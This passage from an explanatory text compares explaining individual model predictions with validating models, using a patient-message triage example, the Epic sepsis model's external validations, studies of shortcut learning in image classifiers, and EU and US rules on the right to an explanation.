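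In the radiology experiment, the short answer averaged 63 words and sometimes mentioned the findings that supported the diagnosis. The benefit of a step-by-step argument over a diagnosis with no explanation could therefore be larger than the experiment measured.

These experiments used written cases, stored images or a mannequin, and none followed what happened to patients afterwards. In a real ward, clinicians can re-examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait for another test. They also see many more alerts, which may leave them less time to read explanations. Nagendran and colleagues point out that, because of these differences, experiments in real hospitals are hard to standardize and would need very large numbers of participants.

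Some of the eight studies that the imaging review rated at low risk of bias did examine systems in use. But a hospital that introduces predictions and explanations together and compares its results with earlier years would not learn which of the two had helped. To find out, it would have to randomly assign clinicians to receive alerts with or without explanations and compare how their patients fared.

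## Explaining a decision and evaluating the model

Suppose a patient writes to the clinic, "Moving a chest of drawers was a pain." The triage classifier gives the message a score of 0.8 because it contains "chest" and "pain", so the clinic treats it as urgent. The Shapley values are 0.3 for "chest" and 0.4 for "pain", and removing either word would reverse the decision. This explanation is faithful to the classifier even though the decision is wrong.

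The message "I have chest pain" gets the same score, attributions and removal sets, but for this message the decision is right. Nobody could tell the two messages apart from these explanations alone. A nurse can if she sees the highlighted words in their sentences, but she learns about only one message at a time. Measuring how often the classifier is wrong requires many messages whose urgency is already known.

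### Counting the errors

Suppose nurses label 1,000 messages without seeing the classifier's output and judge 50 of them urgent. The classifier flags 90 messages, of which 40 are urgent.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 900 | 910 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of urgent messages that the classifier flags (40/50, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of non-urgent messages that it leaves unflagged (900/950, or about 95%). The *positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are right (40/90, or about 44%). *Accuracy* is the share of all messages that it classifies correctly (940/1,000, or 94%). A program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 95%, so accuracy is a poor measure when urgent messages are rare.

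The positive predictive value depends on how common urgent messages are. At a clinic where 10 messages in 1,000 are urgent, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 correct flags and about 52 false alarms, so only 13% of flags would be correct. The explanations would be just as faithful, but a nurse would have much more reason to doubt each flag.

Nurses who respond to flags will soon notice that more than half are false alarms. But someone has to read the 910 unflagged messages to find the 10 urgent ones that the classifier missed. Even then, with only 50 urgent messages, a measured sensitivity of 80% is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 67% and 89%.

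Labelled messages also show whether the scores work as probabilities. A model is well *calibrated* if about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are urgent, and likewise for other scores. Each of the 90 flagged messages scores 0.8 or 0.9, so at least 72 should be urgent, but only 40 are. The Shapley values still add up correctly to 0.8, but a nurse who read that score as an 80% chance of urgency would be badly misled. The clinic could correct this by replacing each score with the share of urgent messages it observed at that score. If the scores stayed in the same order, the AUC would not change, because it depends only on how the model ranks messages, so a model can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated.

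All these figures come from the test messages, and patients at another clinic may write differently. *External validation* means testing a finished model on data from a different place or period than the data its developers used. The newsgroup classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 57% in such a test.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for patient records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The model was a logistic regression that gave each patient a score between 0 and 100, which the software recalculated every 15 minutes.

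In 2021, Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They examined about 38,500 stays at the university's hospital, during which 2,552 patients developed sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation and other reports involving the company. At the hospital's threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), and about seven out of eight flags were false alarms (a positive predictive value of 12%).

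The researchers also considered whether doctors could have learned anything new from the flags. The model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 183 of them involved patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flags to reach one patient whose treatment might have improved.

Part of the gap between the two sets of AUCs came from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's definition relied on billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise, though he says its analysis was not wrong. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis, but it is poor evidence of when it began. An evaluation that uses such codes could count a flag as a success even if doctors were already treating the infection.

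Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the possible reasons for the first model's poor performance. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model's scores could partly reflect what doctors already suspected. An explanation of a single score could have revealed this by listing the antibiotics, but only an evaluation could show how much of the model's apparent success depended on them.

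Later tests of the first version gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Another study, summarized in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

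Epic released a second version in 2022, built from boosted decision trees that each hospital can adjust to its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. To compare the health systems, they chose a threshold for each that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
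| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four systems, but at least 74% of its flags were still false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, mainly because fewer of its patients had sepsis. The thresholds are the clearest reason to test a model locally. Michigan and Emory used the same product, but Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37.

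The sensitivity of 60% was also calculated without some of the patients who had sepsis. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis patients at Michigan. If the model gave no useful warning for any of them, it caught only about 42% of all sepsis patients.

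The results also depend on what counts as a prediction. The table counts each stay once and treats it as a success if any score before sepsis was high. When every score counted separately, the AUC at Emory fell from 0.90 to 0.76. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were followed by the onset of sepsis within four hours. That percentage is closer to what a nurse wants to know when an alarm goes off.

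One weakness of Wong and colleagues' test is that doctors could see the new model's alerts. Their definition of sepsis required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient could then count as a correct prediction. The overall rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals introduced the new version, so this effect was probably small. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

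### The case for relying on validation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that whether a model works should matter more in medicine than whether doctors can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps, because they have evidence that these drugs work. Some treatments that made sense in theory turned out in trials to be useless or harmful. If hospitals accepted less accurate models to get explanations, patients would get worse care.

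Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, but started from the weaknesses of the explanations. A heatmap doesn't show which feature of the highlighted part of an X-ray mattered, so people tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore doubted that current methods could reassure a doctor about a single patient, and recommended thorough internal and external validation instead. They still saw explanations as useful for developers examining a model.

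The experiment in which biased models misled clinicians supports this view, since heatmaps did not eliminate the harm. The first Epic model is another example. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at Michigan. Epic responded to the criticism by saying that customers could see the model's full formula and inputs, according to Fierce Healthcare. If so, the hospitals had a more complete explanation than any SHAP chart could give them.

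Evidence from one hospital is weaker support for using a model elsewhere than a good drug trial is for using a drug elsewhere. Aspirin has much the same effect in Michigan as in Oregon, but a model's performance also depends on which tests a hospital orders and how its staff record them. This is a reason to repeat the validation at each hospital, and again when its practices change, but it doesn't count in favour of explanations.

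One reply to London is that validation measures average performance, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. Ribeiro and colleagues made a related distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. The clinic's positive predictive value of 44% applies to the 90 flagged messages as a group, so the nurse can't tell from it that the message about the chest of drawers is a false alarm.

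Evaluators can report results for narrower groups, such as older patients or people with diabetes, but each group contains fewer cases. Even a large test set will contain no exact match for most patients. An explanation can sometimes show why the model's average performance doesn't apply to a particular case. If a heart rate of 180 contributed most to an alarm, and the doctor sees that the sensor has slipped, she can disregard the alarm without knowing the model's overall performance.

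This reply shows that an explanation can contain useful information that an average lacks, but only experiments can show whether doctors use that information well. Existing experiments give little reason for confidence that explanations help people reject bad advice, except perhaps when the explanation points to a fact the reader can check, as with the sensor. A hospital that introduces explanations as a safeguard should therefore test whether they work as one, in addition to evaluating the model.

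The other reply is that people deserve reasons they can contest. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95% of applicants. A rejected applicant can't tell from this figure whether she is among the other 5%. If the lender tells her that an unpaid debt led to the rejection, and she has paid it, she can show the receipt. London's argument doesn't address her complaint, because it is about whether a tool benefits the patients it is used on. A more accurate model would wrongly reject fewer people, but it would not help those it still wrongly rejected.

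She needs a faithful explanation, and a merely plausible one could harm her. If her income had decided the case but the lender named the debt because it sounded convincing, she would spend her time correcting an error that had not affected the decision.

### Finding faults in the labels and the model

Explanations can also help reveal errors in the labels used to evaluate a model. In the study of adult web pages, Martens and Provost looked at pages that the classifier had classified as adult but that were labeled non-adult. For three of these pages, the removal sets contained 12 to 35 words, many of them sexual terms or parts of age warnings, which strongly suggested that the labels were wrong.

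Other explanations pointed to real errors. Deleting only seven words, including "investments", "index" and "fund", changed the class of one page. Martens and Provost then searched the training data for the most similar page. It shared 44 of the first page's 57 words and had an adult label, although it covered a variety of topics and was probably a list of links to other websites. The developers could then check whether this training page was mislabeled or contained images that the text-based classifier could not use.

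They also explained each of the 46 adult pages that the classifier had missed by finding words whose removal would have made it classify the page as adult. For one page, removing "watch" and "bikini" was enough. The model had learned to treat "bikini" as evidence against adult content, probably because the training data contained too few pages that mixed swimwear with nudity. The overall error rate included this mistake but didn't show what to repair.

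However, correcting labels this way can bias the evaluation. Suppose the clinic reviews only the 50 false alarms in the triage test and decides that 5 of those messages were urgent after all. The number of correct flags rises from 40 to 45, and the positive predictive value rises from 44% to 50%. Some of the 900 messages that the classifier and the nurses both considered harmless might also have been urgent, but nobody has checked them again. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise a model's measured performance but never lower it. A fair review would also include a random sample of the cases where the model and the labels agree.

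Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people compare models. They used the two newsgroup classifiers, the original and the one trained without many of the misleading words. The second did better on new web pages. Crowd workers saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for six documents, with six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and more did so when the software selected documents whose explanations covered many important words than when it picked documents at random.

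In another experiment, crowd workers with no training in machine learning improved the worse classifier. Ten workers each marked words that seemed irrelevant to religion, and the researchers trained a new classifier for each worker without the words that worker had marked. Five more workers then examined each of these ten classifiers, and another five examined each of the resulting 50. Accuracy improved on the test web pages, which the workers did not know about. Each sequence of three rounds took about 11 minutes of work on average.

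Both experiments relied on knowledge that most people have, so a hospital could not expect its staff to choose between two sepsis models so easily. The workers also needed several well-chosen examples. Ribeiro and colleagues state that one explanation is not enough to judge a whole model.

Their best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to classify any animal on a snowy background as a wolf. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of which were correct. The two errors were a husky on snow, classified as a wolf, and a wolf without snow, classified as a husky.

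Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible reason for its predictions. The researchers then showed them the same photographs with the influential parts highlighted. Only 3 still trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially after the researchers had asked how the classifier told the animals apart. Nearly half had already worked out that it used snow from the predictions, two of which were wrong. The students had also taken a course in machine learning, and snow is easy to see and obviously irrelevant to species.

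Similar faults have also arisen by accident in models trained on medical images. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied neural networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The training images of infected patients came from different sources than the other images, so a network could do well by recognizing the source. The networks performed well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. Heatmaps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

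External validation showed that these networks were unreliable, and the heatmaps suggested why. Developers need both kinds of evidence to repair a model. If they knew only that performance had dropped, they might collect more images from the same sources and make no progress. They also could not tell from the heatmaps alone how much the letters affected accuracy.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

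In most of these examples, the reader could recognize the fault on sight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when people don't know what to look for. They trained neural networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted a shortcut in one class. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to all hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

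To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images the network had placed in other classes and counted how many the network then moved to the planted class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for every shortcut and class. This gave them pairs of networks whose explanations they could compare.

When the researchers knew about the shortcut and explained images that contained it, attribution methods could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. On images without the shortcut, the methods could not conclusively distinguish the faulty networks from the normal ones. This is a serious limitation because a developer who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to pick out images that have one. If only a few of a hospital's X-rays carry the tag, most of the explanations she looks at will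 seem normal.

The attribution methods also sometimes highlighted the tag in images given to a normal network, whose output the tag hardly affected. Such a false alarm could lead a developer to waste time repairing a sound model, or to reject it in favour of a worse one.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a heatmap based on gradients, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or a measure of how strongly the network responded to a named concept, such as stripes.

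None of the explanations helped people detect the fault unless the researchers had told them about possible shortcuts. Even then, only the concept measure helped, and only with visible shortcuts. Somebody has to name the concept before using that measure, so people can use it only to check for shortcuts they already suspect.

This is consistent with the wolf experiment, where the students saw two errors that already pointed to the snow, and the explanations made that suspicion easier to confirm. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had no such clue unless the researchers gave them one. Hospitals are usually in the position of the participants who got no clue, for example when a model has learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

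*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation distinguish faulty models from normal ones. But a computer can sometimes detect differences between sets of explanations that a person would miss, and a developer with a single suspect model has no normal copy to compare it with.

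All of these tests of unknown shortcuts used images. A highlighted word in a text is easy to read, whereas a highlighted background in an image may not reveal that the problem is blur. But a reader can only notice the word if they see a document that contains it. External validation can expose a fault that no one suspected, provided that the shortcut stops working in the new data. The model can still pass if every hospital uses the same kind of tag or treats asthma the same way.

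### Explanation and evaluation in law

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation regardless of how accurate the system is. In a case before the EU's highest court, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* identifies the provision at issue as Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions.

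The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and providing only a complex formula is not enough. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that a company can't cite trade secrets to withhold information from the court or data protection authority, which must weigh the competing interests.

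The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation more than a list of Shapley values. For instance, the customer could learn that a higher income would have changed the result, and then check whether the firm had recorded her income correctly. She would not learn how often the firm's assessments are wrong, and the ruling did not depend on their error rate.

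This right mainly covers decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A clinic whose nurses read every message and decide for themselves might fall outside it. The Court had already ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having a person merely approve the score may not remove the duty.

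Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people who believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organization that used the AI system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. It does not cover a medical device that counts as high-risk only because of product safety law, so a patient may have this right for one hospital system but not for another.

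The article was due to apply from August 2026. In July, however, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, and to August 2028 for the rest. Because the right applies only if a system is classified as high-risk, people may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

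Medical device law requires a manufacturer to show that its product is safe and performs as claimed, which it can do without explaining any patient's result. In the United States, software that advises health professionals does not count as a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

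Under the last condition, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs to evaluate the product at all depends on explanation. The reasoning is that a doctor who can check the basis of a recommendation will catch the mistakes. This may hold for a program that applies a published guideline, because the doctor can look up the guideline and compare it with the patient's record. The reasoning is less convincing for a risk score from a model trained on data, because the doctor has no independent way to check how much each feature should have added.

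Even a nurse who can follow every step and calculate the triage score by hand cannot tell from the formula that 50 of its 90 flags are false alarms. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA therefore recommends that developers describe the data behind the software's recommendations and the results of validation studies, as well as the software's logic. But the FDA does not review those results before hospitals start using software that meets all four conditions.
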